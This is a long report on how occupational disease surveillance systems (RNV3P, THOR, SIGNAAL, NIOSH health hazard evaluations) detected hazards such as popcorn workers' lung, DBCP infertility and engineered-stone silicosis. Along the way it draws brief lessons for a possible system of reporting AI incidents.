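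*Programmed health surveillance and detection of emerging diseases in occupational health* (Bonneterre, Faisandier and colleagues, 2010) describes a network of 30 hospital centres and one occupational health service that collected 58,777 reports between 2001 and 2007. The hospital centres see former workers as well as current ones, which helps detect diseases that take decades to appear. The occupational health service follows a well-defined group of current workers, so researchers can use its data to estimate disease rates.

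RNV3P's definition of a potentially new disease is given in *sentinel and alert system detection of new wrds* (2017), a set of slides from a seminar in Brussels. It includes any pairing of a well-defined disease with a well-documented exposure where the evidence looks rather strong to the expert but the literature doesn't cover the link or is inconclusive. It also includes a known pairing found in a new kind of workplace. These are close to the first two kinds of report that SIGNAAL accepts, but RNV3P can also search its whole database for them, not only wait for a doctor to notice one.

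The statistical method comes from drug safety, where regulators collect large numbers of side-effect reports without knowing how many people took each drug. It tests for disproportionality, meaning that a disease makes up a larger share of the reports with one exposure than of the reports without it.

Suppose a database holds 20,000 reports, and 200 of them mention a particular solvent. Six of those 200 patients have systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs. Among the other 19,800 reports, 60 patients have it. These (invented) figures go into a two-by-two table:

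| | Systemic sclerosis | Any other disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent reported | a = 6 | b = 194 | 200 |
| Solvent not reported | c = 60 | d = 19,740 | 19,800 |

*Characterization of adverse reactions to two antihistamine drugs*, a drug-safety study, uses the two most common measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the disease's share of the exposed reports by its share of the unexposed ones:

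PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

In this example, the ratio is 3% (6 ÷ 200) divided by about 0.3% (60 ÷ 19,800), which is about 9.9. If the solvent had no connection with the disease, the 200 reports would contain fewer than one case on average.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

This gives (6 × 19,740) ÷ (194 × 60), or about 10.2. The two measures are close because the disease is rare in both groups. They differ more for common diseases. If a disease made up half of the exposed reports and a quarter of the others, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

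Both ratios are unreliable when the counts are small. If another exposure appeared in only five of the 20,000 reports, and one of those five patients had systemic sclerosis, the PRR would be about 62. That would look far more alarming than 9.9, but it would be based on a single patient.

Researchers therefore require a minimum number of cases and a margin for chance. The antihistamine study requires at least five reports of a pair, an ROR above 2, and a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for random variation) with a lower end above 1. *Real-world safety of Symdeko*, a study of a cystic fibrosis drug, requires only three reports. The solvent example would pass both tests, since its ROR has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24. That interval is very wide, so the data are more useful for deciding whether to investigate the pair than for estimating how strong the link is.

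Testing thousands of pairs also produces false signals. RNV3P's data for 2001 to 2009 contain 81,132 observations and 11,627 different pairs of disease and exposure. If none of these pairs reflected a real link and the test wrongly flagged 2.5% of them, researchers would still have about 290 signals to investigate. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but it would also miss some real hazards, especially those with only a few cases so far.

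Even a large ratio based on plenty of cases doesn't prove that the exposure causes the disease. People who use the solvent may also breathe silica dust, which doctors already associate with systemic sclerosis. Or doctors may have started referring every solvent user with hard skin after a newspaper ran a story about the solvent. The ratio also doesn't show how likely workers are to fall ill, because a PRR of 9.9 compares shares of reports, and the table doesn't show how many healthy people use the solvent.

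A low ratio doesn't prove safety either. Suppose the solvent also causes skin rashes, and doctors send in another 1,000 reports about them. The six cases of systemic sclerosis are now 0.5% of 1,200 reports, and the PRR falls from 9.9 to about 1.7. The risk of systemic sclerosis hasn't changed, but a researcher who looked only at ratios above 2 would miss it.

Bonneterre and colleagues tested seven measures on the 2001–2009 data, mainly by comparing how they ranked the pairs. The PRR, the ROR and a Bayesian method called BCPNN behaved fairly similarly, while others, including one based on the Poisson distribution, gave different results. The team chose the PRR because the more complex methods added nothing useful on these data. That is a good reason to prefer a simple formula, but agreement between measures doesn't show that the top-ranked pairs are real hazards. To test that, researchers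 would need to follow up the signals and count how many were confirmed.

Bonneterre and colleagues propose following up in stages. A computer calculates the PRR for every pair and removes those already known, then experts investigate the rest. Bonneterre and colleagues describe the procedure as a way to generate hypotheses before anyone starts an epidemiological or laboratory study. In the 2010 paper, for example, the statistical methods picked out new exposures and industries to investigate as possible causes of systemic sclerosis.

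RNV3P also has a set procedure for spreading the word. Palmen lists three levels of alert:

1. Clinicians inside the network hear about the possible risk.
2. The network informs its partner organisations and looks for similar cases elsewhere.
3. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, spreads the alert widely and informs the authorities so that they can act.

The first two levels let the network share a weak suspicion without alerting the public. A doctor in Lyon may remember a similar patient only after hearing about one in Lille.

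The same formulas would work on reports about AI, with products in place of exposures and failures in place of diseases. They don't require the number of users, which developers may not publish. But publicity and masking could badly distort the results. Thousands of complaints that a popular chatbot makes up facts could hide a handful of reports of something more dangerous, just as the rashes hide the sclerosis. Frequent updates would also be a problem, because a centre that counted each version separately would often have too few reports about each.

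### THOR: estimating rates

THOR, the Health and Occupation Research network at the University of Manchester, was designed to measure how common a disease is, which neither a panel's verdict nor a ratio of reports can show. The workplace safety regulators of Britain and Ireland partly fund it. *The Health and Occupation Research Network* (Carder, Hussey and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a group of schemes for different kinds of doctor. Chest physicians have reported to SWORD since 1989, and skin specialists to EPIDERM since 1993. Occupational physicians joined in 1996 and family doctors in 2005.

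By January 2016 more than 1,000 doctors were enrolled, all of them volunteers. They sent in about 1,700 cases during 2015, an average of fewer than two each. THOR's organisers try to keep the work light. In a 2011 survey, doctors said reporting a case took two to five minutes. They can hand the task to a colleague as long as they take responsibility for the diagnosis. In return for reporting, they get regular feedback and can ask the team to search the database for them.

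The network also limits the work by asking some doctors to report for only one randomly chosen month a year, while others report every month. Each case from a doctor who reports for one month counts as twelve in the annual estimate. Suppose 20 chest physicians report every month and send 90 cases over a year, while another 240 report for one month each and send 60 cases in total. The estimated total for all 260 is 90 + (60 × 12), or 810 cases.

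Multiplying by twelve also multiplies the effect of chance. Those 60 cases could easily have been 45 or 75, which would have made the estimate for the doctors who report once a year 540 or 900 instead of 720. Doctors may add to the error by including a memorable patient they saw the month before. The THOR team tested the effect of sampling in a randomised trial that compared it with continuous reporting.

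The drawback is more serious for early warning. If a doctor who reports for one randomly chosen month a year sees a single patient with a new disease, there is an 11 in 12 chance that the visit falls outside that month and goes unreported. This sampling suits common conditions, where missing most cases does little harm to the estimate. A centre that also wants reports of rare events needs to let its reporters submit them at any time.

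Dividing the estimated number of cases by the number of workers gives a rate. If 30 million people are at work, 810 cases a year is 2.7 per 100,000 workers. SWORD's first rates used the whole UK workforce as the denominator. The team later adjusted them for chest physicians who didn't take part or didn't respond, since those doctors presumably see cases too. Carder and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions behind the adjustments remain unresolved, and that the true rate probably lies between the different estimates.

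Other denominators are harder to find. Only about 1% of Britain's family doctors report to THOR, and their patients may do different jobs from the population as a whole. The team therefore uses census data and the postcodes of the doctors' practices to estimate what work the patients do. For a disease that appears decades after exposure, the denominator is the workforce at the time of exposure. It may be possible to estimate how many people work with flour or coal, but it is much harder to count those who handle soap and detergents.

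One way around the problem is to study changes over time instead of absolute rates. If the number of people who handle detergents stays fairly steady, a rise in reported rashes can be informative even if nobody knows exactly how many people that is. But trends are reliable only if doctors' commitment to reporting also stays steady. Carder and colleagues describe "reporter fatigue", in which doctors stay enrolled but become less committed to reporting. If every doctor gradually came to report half as many cases, the rate of work-related disease would appear to halve even if it hadn't changed.

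Reporting fatigue is hard to spot because many tired doctors still reply. Doctors who have seen no cases in their reporting month answer "I have nothing to report". The THOR team suspects that some of these answers are false zeros, sent by doctors who saw a case but were too busy to describe it. The team checks whether doctors send more zeros or miss more replies the longer they belong to the scheme. Its statistical models of trends also account for fatigue, seasonal patterns and changes in the number of doctors reporting.

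With those corrections, THOR has shown trends that a simple count of reports could have hidden. Work-related asthma and contact dermatitis (a skin inflammation) declined overall, but some problems showed signs of increasing, including asthma from flour among bakers, skin allergies to acrylates among nail technicians, and irritated skin from hand washing among healthcare workers. THOR's data also showed that skin allergies from cement fell after an EU directive reduced workers' exposure to chromate in the cement.

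THOR is also useful for checking single suspicions. Its database holds more than 100,000 case reports, and Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sent the THOR team about 200 enquiries between 2002 and 2014. The regulator used the answers to test anecdotes against broader evidence and to decide where to run campaigns. Reports reach the regulator more directly through THOR than through SIGNAAL, but the regulator must already suspect a problem to ask about it.

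An AI incident reporting system could use the one-month design for everyday errors. Asking every office worker to record each made-up fact from a chatbot would exhaust them within weeks, but a different random group could do it each month. Companies' usage records could provide the denominator, such as the number of tasks an agent carried out. The centre would still need an open channel for serious events, and it would have to watch for false zeros. Workers who are used to a tool's mistakes may stop noticing them, and the data would then look as if the tool had improved.

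### Missing exposures, missing workers and weak links to prevention

In a project on alert and sentinel systems across Europe that ended in 2018, EU-OSHA identified 75 surveillance systems used in 26 countries (EU-OSHA, 2018). EU-OSHA's *Alert and sentinel approaches for the identification of work-related diseases* (2018) analysed 12 of them in depth and recommended ways to set up and improve such systems. The project also found that a country can add an alert function to a monitoring system it already has instead of building a new one.

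EU-OSHA was more critical in the project's earlier literature review, finding that systems often collect no assessment of exposure at the workplace, that they cover some groups of workers and some diseases poorly, and that their links to workplace prevention are weak.

Missing exposure data affect both ways of looking for new diseases. A panel that receives a report about plastic dust needs to know which plastic, how much dust and for how long. In a database search, a vague or wrong exposure code puts the patient in the wrong row of the two-by-two table. If nobody measured the exposure at the time, the specialist has to rely on what the patient remembers.

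In *A human sentinel surveillance framework for comprehensive exposure assessment* (2025), Aktaş, Chbihi and colleagues propose filling this gap by recruiting workplace health professionals as sentinel reporters of exposures as well as illnesses. One of them, Lode Godderis, also co-wrote the 2016 article on SIGNAAL. The reporters would have to complete online training before collecting any data. They would then fill in standard questionnaires and, in some projects, collect biological samples for a laboratory to measure chemicals in. The paper has no results of its own, but it cites a Belgian study, PROBE, that used sentinel surveillance to collect data on exposure to benzene, diesel exhaust and wood dust.

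Gaps in coverage depend partly on who can report. If a system accepts reports only from occupational physicians, workers whose employers don't have one can't easily get their cases into it. Even broad systems have gaps. *Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases*, a systematic review, calls the UK's surveillance the most comprehensive and lists rheumatologists and audiologists among those who report to it. But according to Carder and colleagues, the audiologists' scheme stopped collecting data in 2006, and the schemes for rheumatologists and psychiatrists stopped in 2009. Family doctors and occupational physicians now report the muscle, joint and mental disorders instead. EU-OSHA found that mental ill health is among the conditions poorly covered across Europe.

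THOR's researchers compare their rates with those from other sources, including surveys in which workers report their own illnesses. Carder and colleagues expect physicians' reports to miss cases and self-reports to overstate them, so comparing the two gives a rough range for the true rate. Capture-recapture, a related method, uses the overlap between sources to estimate how many cases none of them recorded.

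A few systems let workers report directly. Palmen lists systems in Denmark, Latvia and Switzerland, and GAST, a French network of occupational health warning groups. Employers and trade union delegates can also report to GAST and to the Danish system. GAST has a group of experts evaluate the reports, including epidemiologists, an occupational physician and a medical inspector from the labour authorities. GAST is a closer precedent for workers reporting AI incidents than SIGNAAL or RNV3P, because workers don't have to persuade a doctor before their report reaches the experts. Palmen shows that this arrangement is possible but doesn't describe how well workers' reports perform in it, so whether it finds hazards sooner remains open.

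The weak connection to prevention may be the hardest of these problems for a research network to fix by itself. In most of the countries Palmen surveyed, an expert group follows up a possible new risk, but only the United Kingdom and Norway listed labour inspections among the steps taken. Experts can conclude that plastic dust is damaging workers' lungs, but they usually have no power to enter the factory or make the employer install ventilation. Palmen recommended in 2016 that Europe's policy makers discuss how to regulate substances effectively once experts confirm the risk. A panel on AI incidents would face the same difficulty unless a regulator or the developers had agreed in advance to act on its findings.

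## Popcorn workers' lung: from a cluster of patients to a regulator

In May 2000, an occupational physician reported eight people with severe lung disease to Missouri's health department. All had worked at the same microwave popcorn factory. CDC's *Fixed Obstructive Lung Disease in Workers at a Microwave Popcorn Factory* records that four were on lung transplant waiting lists. Their illness resembled bronchiolitis obliterans, in which inflammation and scarring narrow the lungs' smallest airways, usually permanently. Doctors knew the disease could follow exposure to gases such as chlorine, ammonia or nitrogen dioxide, but the factory used none that could explain it.

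Sources differ slightly on the number of patients. The final report on the plant, *NIOSH Health Hazard Evaluation Report* (Kanwal, Kullman and colleagues, 2006), gives nine, as does *Bronchiolitis obliterans syndrome in popcorn production plant workers* (2004), a review of the patients' medical records.

### Seven years before anyone told the state

The patients had fallen ill between 1993 and 2000, so the plant had been harming people for about seven years by the time the state heard of it. *Clinical Bronchiolitis Obliterans in Workers at a Microwave-Popcorn Plant* (Kreiss, Gomaa and colleagues, 2002) describes one patient in detail. She was 40 when she took her first job, on the packaging line, in October 1993. She had never smoked and was used to walking three to five miles a day.

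Five months later she began to cough. An allergist diagnosed bronchitis, hay fever and asthma, but an asthma inhaler didn't help. By June 1994 the amount of air she could blow out in one second (a standard measure called FEV1) was 30% of the normal value for someone like her. She stopped work that month and joined a transplant waiting list in 1995. At the end of 2001 she still had not received a transplant, and her FEV1 was down to 21% of normal.

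Her doctors had little evidence pointing to the factory. Doctors usually look for symptoms that ease away from work, and her cough did not. None of the eight patients remembered an accident or a leak before their symptoms started. Asthma and bronchitis are far more common than bronchiolitis obliterans, so they were reasonable first guesses for a doctor with only one such patient.

According to FoodNavigator's *Flavour production* (2002), health officials did not at first connect the illnesses with the patients' jobs. A physician reported the eight cases to the state only after a lawyer learned of them. The physician was acting outside any sentinel system, because Missouri was not one of the ten original SENSOR states and bronchiolitis obliterans was not one of SENSOR's target conditions.

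The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules, cites an earlier warning in *Occupational Exposure to Diacetyl and Food Flavorings Containing Diacetyl* (2009). In 1986, NIOSH reported on two former employees of a company that blended bakery flavourings, including one called "cinnabutter". Both had severe lung disease compatible with bronchiolitis obliterans. Few scientists noticed the danger from flavourings until the popcorn cases 14 years later.

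### What eight cases could show

The state first looked at where the patients had worked. Workers at the plant mixed soybean oil, salt and butter flavouring in a large heated tank, which gave off visible dust and a strong buttery smell. Of roughly 560 people who had worked there since 1992, 425 had left. Health officials asked workers and managers how many of those 425 had done each job.

| Job | Distance from the mixing tank | Former workers (estimated) | Cases |
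|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Direct contact | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Microwave packaging | 5 to 30 metres | 276 | 4 (1%) |
| Other work | More than 30 metres | 136 | 0 |

The denominators are rough, but the pattern is steep enough that moderate errors in them would not remove it. CDC also estimated that the eight cases were five to eleven times the expected number of work-related respiratory conditions from toxic substances. That comparison is weaker because the expected number comes from reported cases, and underreporting makes it too low.

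The table made the tank the obvious suspect without identifying anything in it. In August 2000 the state asked NIOSH for help.

### Health Hazard Evaluations

NIOSH investigated the plant through its Health Hazard Evaluation programme. The state requested this evaluation, but workers can also request one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for Health Hazard Evaluations* (1972), the request can come from an employer, a union that represents the workers, or an employee with written authorisation from two colleagues. In a workplace of three people or fewer, an employee can make the request without authorisation.

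The evaluation is free, and NIOSH will keep the requesters' names from the employer if they ask. They must describe their concern and the work it comes from, but they need to name the substance only if they know it, so the programme suits hazards that nobody has identified yet. If a hazard is well recognised and a safety standard already covers it, NIOSH advises workers to complain to OSHA instead.

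NIOSH first decides whether there is reasonable cause to investigate, and has to tell the requester in writing if it declines. If it goes ahead, its officers may enter the workplace "without delay", copy relevant records, take air samples and question anyone in private. They can also examine workers who consent. They may arrive unannounced if a warning would spoil the investigation. (In state and local government workplaces, NIOSH's *HHE Program Information* notes, the institute's authority is more limited and it may need the employer's cooperation.)

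Afterwards the employer must normally post the findings near the affected workers for 30 days. NIOSH also sends the findings to the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA. If NIOSH finds that a substance is potentially toxic and no standard covers it, the agency must tell the Secretary of Labor immediately.

But NIOSH does not enforce safety standards, and its findings are recommendations. The programme has a right to enter workplaces, which SIGNAAL and RNV3P lack, but it depends on another body to compel changes.

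NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Program* (2021) reports more than 16,700 completed requests. CBS News reported that the layoffs of April 2025 severely disrupted the investigations. The government has since reversed the layoffs, but ISHN's *Wonderful news 600 NIOSH employees are reinstated* (2026) reports that 233 people, about 22% of NIOSH's staff, had left within the past year.

A similar right for AI would let three clerks ask an outside body to examine a tool's logs when they knew only that something kept going wrong. They would not first need to work out whether the model, its instructions or the office network was at fault.

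### The plant study

In November 2000 NIOSH surveyed the people still working at the plant. Of about 135 workers, 117 answered a questionnaire, and nearly all of these also did breathing tests and had chest X-rays. Kreiss and colleagues compared the results with those of a national health survey that had asked the same questions, adjusting for age and smoking.

The workers had 2.6 times the expected rates of chronic cough and of breathlessness on exertion. Breathing tests showed airway obstruction (air leaving the lungs too slowly) at 3.3 times the expected rate, and at 10.8 times the expected rate among those who had never smoked. Only two of the 21 workers with obstruction improved significantly with an inhaler, so asthma is unlikely to explain most of these cases. About a quarter of the workers with obstruction had no respiratory symptoms, so a system based on complaints would have missed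 them.

A high rate across the plant doesn't show what caused it, so Kreiss and colleagues measured diacetyl, a chemical that tastes of butter, in the air of each work area. The average was about 32 parts per million in the mixing room, 1.9 on the microwave packaging lines and 0.04 in the offices, warehouse and other areas away from microwave popcorn. They calculated each worker's total exposure by multiplying the time spent in each job by the average level there and adding the results, so a month in the mixing room counted for more than a year on the packaging lines.

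They then ranked the workers by total exposure and split them into four equal groups, which works out at 29 people in each.

| Total exposure to diacetyl | Airway obstruction | Any abnormal breathing test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Second quarter | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| Third quarter | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Highest quarter | 27.6% | 37.9% |

The percentages for obstruction correspond to three, three, seven and eight people. These are small numbers, but average FEV1 also fell from each group to the next. Many of the workers had breathed other harmful substances, and 40% reported exposure from farming. Farming can't explain the trend, because the workers with the most diacetyl exposure had done the least of it.

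The survey probably understated the harm because it covered only current workers, and the sickest people had already left. The exposure estimates are also uncertain, because they apply air levels from late 2000 to work done years earlier.

The quality-control room didn't quite fit the pattern. Its average diacetyl level was only 0.56 parts per million, yet five of its six workers had obstruction. Each of them popped about 100 bags of popcorn per shift in a poorly ventilated room. One possible explanation is that short bursts of vapour from opening the bags do more harm than the average level suggests.

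### How suspicion settled on diacetyl

The air in the mixing room contained more than 100 volatile chemicals, none of them a known occupational cause of the disease. NIOSH chose diacetyl as a marker for the mixture because it was the most plentiful chemical. Anyone who breathed more diacetyl also breathed more of the other chemicals in the vapour, so the study linked the disease more firmly to butter-flavouring vapour than to diacetyl itself.

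Animal experiments helped to separate the effects of diacetyl from those of other flavouring ingredients. Early CDC work suggested that vapour from a butter flavouring used at the plant severely damaged the lining of animals' airways. Later studies, reviewed in *The Burden of Respiratory Abnormalities Among Workers at Coffee Roasting and Packaging*, found that inhaled diacetyl also caused severe injury. But in 2009 OSHA still warned that other ingredients might contribute.

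The factory could act before that question was settled. NIOSH recommended better ventilation, respirators for the mixers and a closed-off mixing area. Kanwal and colleagues report that average diacetyl levels fell between January 2001 and May 2003, from 38 parts per million to 0.46 in the mixing room and from 1.69 to 0.002 for machine operators in packaging.

NIOSH kept testing the workers' breathing until August 2003. Among people who took at least three tests, 22% of those hired before the first survey had a marked decline in FEV1, compared with 7% of those hired after it. The difference suggests that the controls helped, though the workers hired earlier may have been getting worse because of damage they already had. Mixers were still at risk. Of nine people who worked as mixers after the first survey, four had a marked decline, and one lost 2.8 litres of FEV1 in under three years.

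### What the regulators did

CDC published an account of the cluster in April 2002 and asked doctors to report suspected cases in anyone who worked with food flavourings. The agency also pointed out a gap in the rules. The Food and Drug Administration judged flavourings by whether they were safe to eat, but a flavouring that is safe to eat may still be harmful to breathe all day over a heated tank. OSHA had no limit for diacetyl in workplace air.

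NIOSH then investigated five more popcorn plants. Across four of the plants it studied, a total of six current workers had signs consistent with bronchiolitis obliterans, so the problem extended beyond one badly ventilated factory.

The push for a federal rule came from unions. In July 2006 the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the Teamsters petitioned OSHA for an emergency temporary standard, which the agency can impose without its usual long consultation. UFCW's *Emergency Petition Assails OSHA* (2006) says that OSHA's own scientists had urged broader action in 2002 and 2003 without success. This is the union's account, written during a campaign.

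OSHA refused the petition in September 2007, 14 months after receiving it, because it thought the evidence did not meet the strict legal test for an emergency standard. It accepted that workers might be at risk and promised to write an ordinary rule instead. In the meantime it had ordered inspections of every plant that made butter-flavoured microwave popcorn.

The ordinary rule moved slowly. In January 2009 OSHA published a notice asking for information, then withdrew it in March to move sooner to the next step, a government panel that consults small businesses about a draft rule. The panel was due to meet in May. That October OSHA extended its inspections to factories that make flavourings. There was still no federal standard in December 2010, more than ten years after the doctor's report, when OSHA issued a bulletin that, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Recommends Safety Measures to Protect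 Workers from Diacetyl Exposure* (2010), "strongly recommends" safety measures.

California acted sooner, partly because it had cases of its own. The state learned of two workers with confirmed bronchiolitis obliterans at separate flavouring plants, and by January 2007 it had found six more suspected cases at three other plants. All eight workers mixed flavouring ingredients. UFCW's *Emergency Petition Seeks Immediate Action on Lethal Popcorn Flavoring* (2006) describes a union petition to the state's standards board in August 2006. California's standard, the first in the country, took effect on December 2, 2010, as Occupational Health & Safety's *California Becomes First State to Set Safety Guidelines for Diacetyl* (2010) reported.

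The California Department of Industrial Relations' current regulation, *Occupational Exposure to Food Flavorings Containing Diacetyl*, applies in full to workplaces that use diacetyl or products containing at least 1% diacetyl. Employers at these workplaces must reduce exposure to the lowest feasible level. Employers who use products with less diacetyl have duties only once a doctor diagnoses an employee with work-related fixed obstructive lung disease. They must then arrange medical monitoring for that employee and report the diagnosis to the regulator, which can require further precautions. This puts the idea of a sentinel event into law, since a single case is enough to involve the regulator.

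### Substitutes and coffee

Many popcorn makers replaced diacetyl. Potera (2012), in *Still Searching for Better Butter Flavoring*, reports that some manufacturers switched to 2,3-pentanedione, a closely related chemical that they assumed was safer. Studies in rodents then suggested that it may damage the airways as badly as diacetyl does.

A plant that uses the substitute 2,3-pentanedione and no diacetyl falls under California's rule only after a worker has a diagnosis. An AI rule that named one faulty model would leave a similar gap if companies could switch to a closely related model.

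The disease also appeared in the coffee industry. *Obliterative Bronchiolitis in Workers in a Coffee-Processing Facility* (Huff, Stocks and colleagues, 2013) describes two workers at a small plant in Texas. Doctors at first misdiagnosed both, more than a decade after the popcorn patients began to fall ill. *The Burden of Respiratory Abnormalities* reports five cases among former workers of one US coffee plant between 2012 and 2015. CDC's 2002 appeal to doctors had covered anyone who worked with food flavourings, but a doctor who thinks of the disease as "popcorn lung" may not ask a coffee worker about flavourings.

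### DBCP: workers who compared notes

In 1977 workers at a pesticide plant in Lathrop, California, found a hazard themselves. Bingham's *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* describes how several men told each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. One already had a child but had been trying for another for almost two years. The men worked with DBCP, and one worker told the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Good Neighbor Policy* that they handled it "like you would water".

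Their union asked Donald Whorton, a doctor at Berkeley, to investigate, and the company later did the same. In July the union also contacted Eula Bingham, then the head of OSHA. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination* (1978) reports that medical tests that month showed that men who had worked with DBCP were more likely than others to have abnormal sperm counts. The plant stopped using the pesticide late that summer. NIOSH credited the discovery to one worker who kept asking whether his job was the cause.

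Somebody in the industry had suspected the danger about 17 years before the men at Lathrop rediscovered it. Bingham's chapter quotes a contractor for Shell who joked in about 1960 that he had found a male contraceptive.

DBCP was easier to act on than butter flavouring because a sperm count gives a quick result and the men already had one chemical to suspect rather than more than 100. But both clusters were discovered because several people at one workplace had the same unusual problem and somebody connected their cases. At Lathrop the workers did this over lunch, while in Missouri it took a lawyer and a doctor and happened only after the patients had left the plant.

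People who use the same AI product often work for different employers, so they are unlikely to compare experiences with each other. The surveillance centre would have to make the comparison for them. Each report would therefore need to record the product and version as carefully as a doctor should record a patient's job. It would also need to describe what happened in enough detail for the centre to reconsider the cause if the first diagnosis was wrong. A report with only the words "software bug" would be about as uninformative as a popcorn worker's chart with only the word "asthma".

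## Silicosis from engineered stone: repeated warnings and uneven action

Doctors have known for centuries that silica dust scars the lungs, whereas few scientists suspected diacetyl before popcorn workers fell ill. NIOSH made silicosis a SENSOR target, although the disease often develops too slowly to meet the criterion of short latency. Yet since the late 1990s, engineered stone, a new source of silica dust, has injured countertop workers in one country after another, and doctors in each country largely had to discover the problem for themselves.

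Manufacturers make engineered stone, which shops often sell as "quartz", by crushing quartz or a similar mineral into powder, mixing it with resin and pigment, and pressing it into slabs. *Petition 609 to Revise 8 CCR § 5204* (Noth, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, puts the stone's crystalline silica content at 85–95%. Granite contains 10–45% and marble less than 5%. Workers in small shops risk silicosis when they cut, grind and polish the slabs to fit a kitchen, especially if they do it without water. Silicosis has no cure, and the lung scarring continues after a worker leaves the job.

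Engineered stone can cause silicosis unusually fast. *Artificial stone silicosis* (Feary, Devaraj and colleagues, 2024) describes the first eight British patients, whose median age was 34. Four of them had been exposed to stone dust for only four to eight years. In California, however, the median patient was 46 at diagnosis and had 22 years of exposure to silica dust.

### How each country found its cases

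Doctors at the national lung transplant centre were the first in Israel to notice silicosis from engineered stone. Leso, Fontana and colleagues (2019) report in *Artificial Stone Associated Silicosis* that the centre evaluated 25 patients with the disease between 1997 and 2010. All had worked with the same synthetic stone, mostly cutting it dry, and all said their workplaces had no dust controls. The doctors published their findings in 2012, up to 15 years after the first of these patients arrived.

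By the time a transplant centre discovers a hazard, its patients' lungs are already failing. Israeli regulations require silica workers to have a medical check every two years and a chest X-ray every five, according to *Occupational Silica Exposure and Dose–Response for Related Disorders*. These checks should find many cases before anyone needs a transplant. But when the centre's doctors published, they knew of no government dust measurements in the workshops. A later study of the centre's transplant patients, whose average age was about 50, cites labour ministry readings at ten times Israel's limit during dry cutting.

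In Spain, the first cases around the Bay of Cádiz appeared in 2009, and doctors had diagnosed 46 workers in the province by 2012. Most worked in small family businesses and had 9 to 17 years of exposure. Forty-two had simple silicosis and four had the more severe, complicated form. The workers said nobody had ever measured the dust, and Leso and colleagues note that official inspections supported their accounts.

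National death statistics would not have revealed the outbreak. *Silicosis mortality in Spain (1999–2020)* found that silicosis deaths fell over the period, so the overall decline hid any deaths from engineered stone. Spain's health ministry updated its silicosis surveillance protocol in 2020, 11 years after the first Cádiz cases.

Australian doctors identified seven cases between 2011 and 2016. The patients had worked with the stone for only 4 to 10 years, but six already had progressive massive fibrosis, in which the scars merge into large masses. In 2018 the state of Queensland began offering screening to every countertop worker at risk. This came about seven years after the first Australian case, but it was a much broader search than the other countries had made.

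The United States had early warnings too. Doctors described a Texas countertop worker with silicosis in 2015, and OSHA and NIOSH issued a hazard alert for the industry the same year. OSHA halved its limit for silica dust in 2016. *Severe Silicosis in Engineered Stone Fabrication Workers* (Rose, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2019) reported the first American cluster, with 18 cases from four states, including two deaths. Eleven of the patients were under 50.

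Each state found its cases independently:

- California's health department found a 37-year-old man in hospital discharge records.
- A Colorado lung specialist, who usually saw two silicosis cases a year, searched her own records and found seven in 18 months.
- Texas received reports of a cluster at one factory.
- Washington found one case in workers' compensation claims.

The Colorado cases were reported to OSHA and the state health department as "occupational sentinel health events", a term Rutstein's group introduced in 1983.

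The California man had worked from 2004 to 2013 at a company where state inspectors measured silica dust in 2009 at up to 22 times the legal limit. He developed symptoms in 2012 and died in 2018 at the age of 38. The health department found his record in January 2019. The state therefore had evidence of the hazard ten years before it identified a case, but the measurement did not lead anyone to look for sick workers in time to help him.

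In July 2023 doctors and state investigators reported 52 California patients with silicosis from engineered stone. Their median age was 45. Twenty had progressive massive fibrosis at diagnosis, and at least ten had died. California adopted emergency rules that December, almost five years after finding its first case.

The pattern has continued. *Silicosis Among Engineered Stone Workers in Ontario, Canada* (Abdelsayad, Lau and Tarlo, 2026), the first Canadian case series, described 20 patients. It appeared in October 2026, 14 years after the Israeli report.

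### Why the warnings did not protect the next workers

Gandhi, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active Surveillance of Engineered Stone Workers Facilitates Early Identification of Silicosis* that California followed up its first case thoroughly partly because officials knew about outbreaks elsewhere. The foreign reports helped the surveillance centre recognise what it had found, but they did much less to protect the people cutting the stone. US imports of quartz surfaces grew by about 800% between 2010 and 2018, while the evidence of harm was accumulating.

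One reason is that most of the employers are small. Noth and colleagues estimate that California has 1,342 fabrication shops, with a median of five employees. Shops this small rarely have a safety specialist and are hard for regulators to find. An international network such as Modernet can tell a specialist abroad about a new risk, but the owner of a five-person shop is unlikely to hear from it.

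The workers also had little power to act on a warning. Almost all of California's patients are Latino men. Noth and colleagues describe a mostly foreign-born workforce with limited English, little health insurance and no union, and say fear of immigration enforcement makes workers less likely to report unsafe conditions. The DBCP workers at Lathrop had a union that could hire a doctor, but the stone workers often had to rely on an emergency department, where about half of the 52 patients first sought care.

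Doctors initially misdiagnosed 30 of the 52 patients, most often with pneumonia or tuberculosis. Doctors also commonly mistake silicosis for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can look very similar on a scan. Even a correct diagnosis might go unreported, because California did not require doctors to report silicosis until June 2025.

AI products can spread to workplaces in many countries faster than a building material can. Surveillance centres for AI could share signals, but the stone case suggests this wouldn't be enough unless somebody also warned small employers and their staff. However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can often change or withdraw it for every customer at once, which nobody can do with slabs already in thousands of workshops.

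### Waiting for reports or testing the workers

Health agencies can wait for cases to appear in hospital records or doctors' reports (passive surveillance) or look for them, for example by testing everyone at a workplace (active surveillance). Gandhi and colleagues compared the two approaches among 18 California patients diagnosed between 2006 and 2020. Seven were identified through hospital discharge data, and the other 11 through medical tests after a workplace inspection or reports prompted by the health department's outreach.

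| | Passive (7 patients) | Active (11 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or had a lung transplant when the state found them | 6 (86%) | 2 (18%) |
| Average FEV1 at diagnosis, compared with normal | 36% | 77% |

Some of this difference arises because hospital records include only people ill enough to be admitted, while tests of current employees miss anyone too ill to work. The comparison therefore can't show that earlier detection saved lives. Still, a centre relying on hospital data will usually learn about a workplace only after someone there has suffered irreversible harm.

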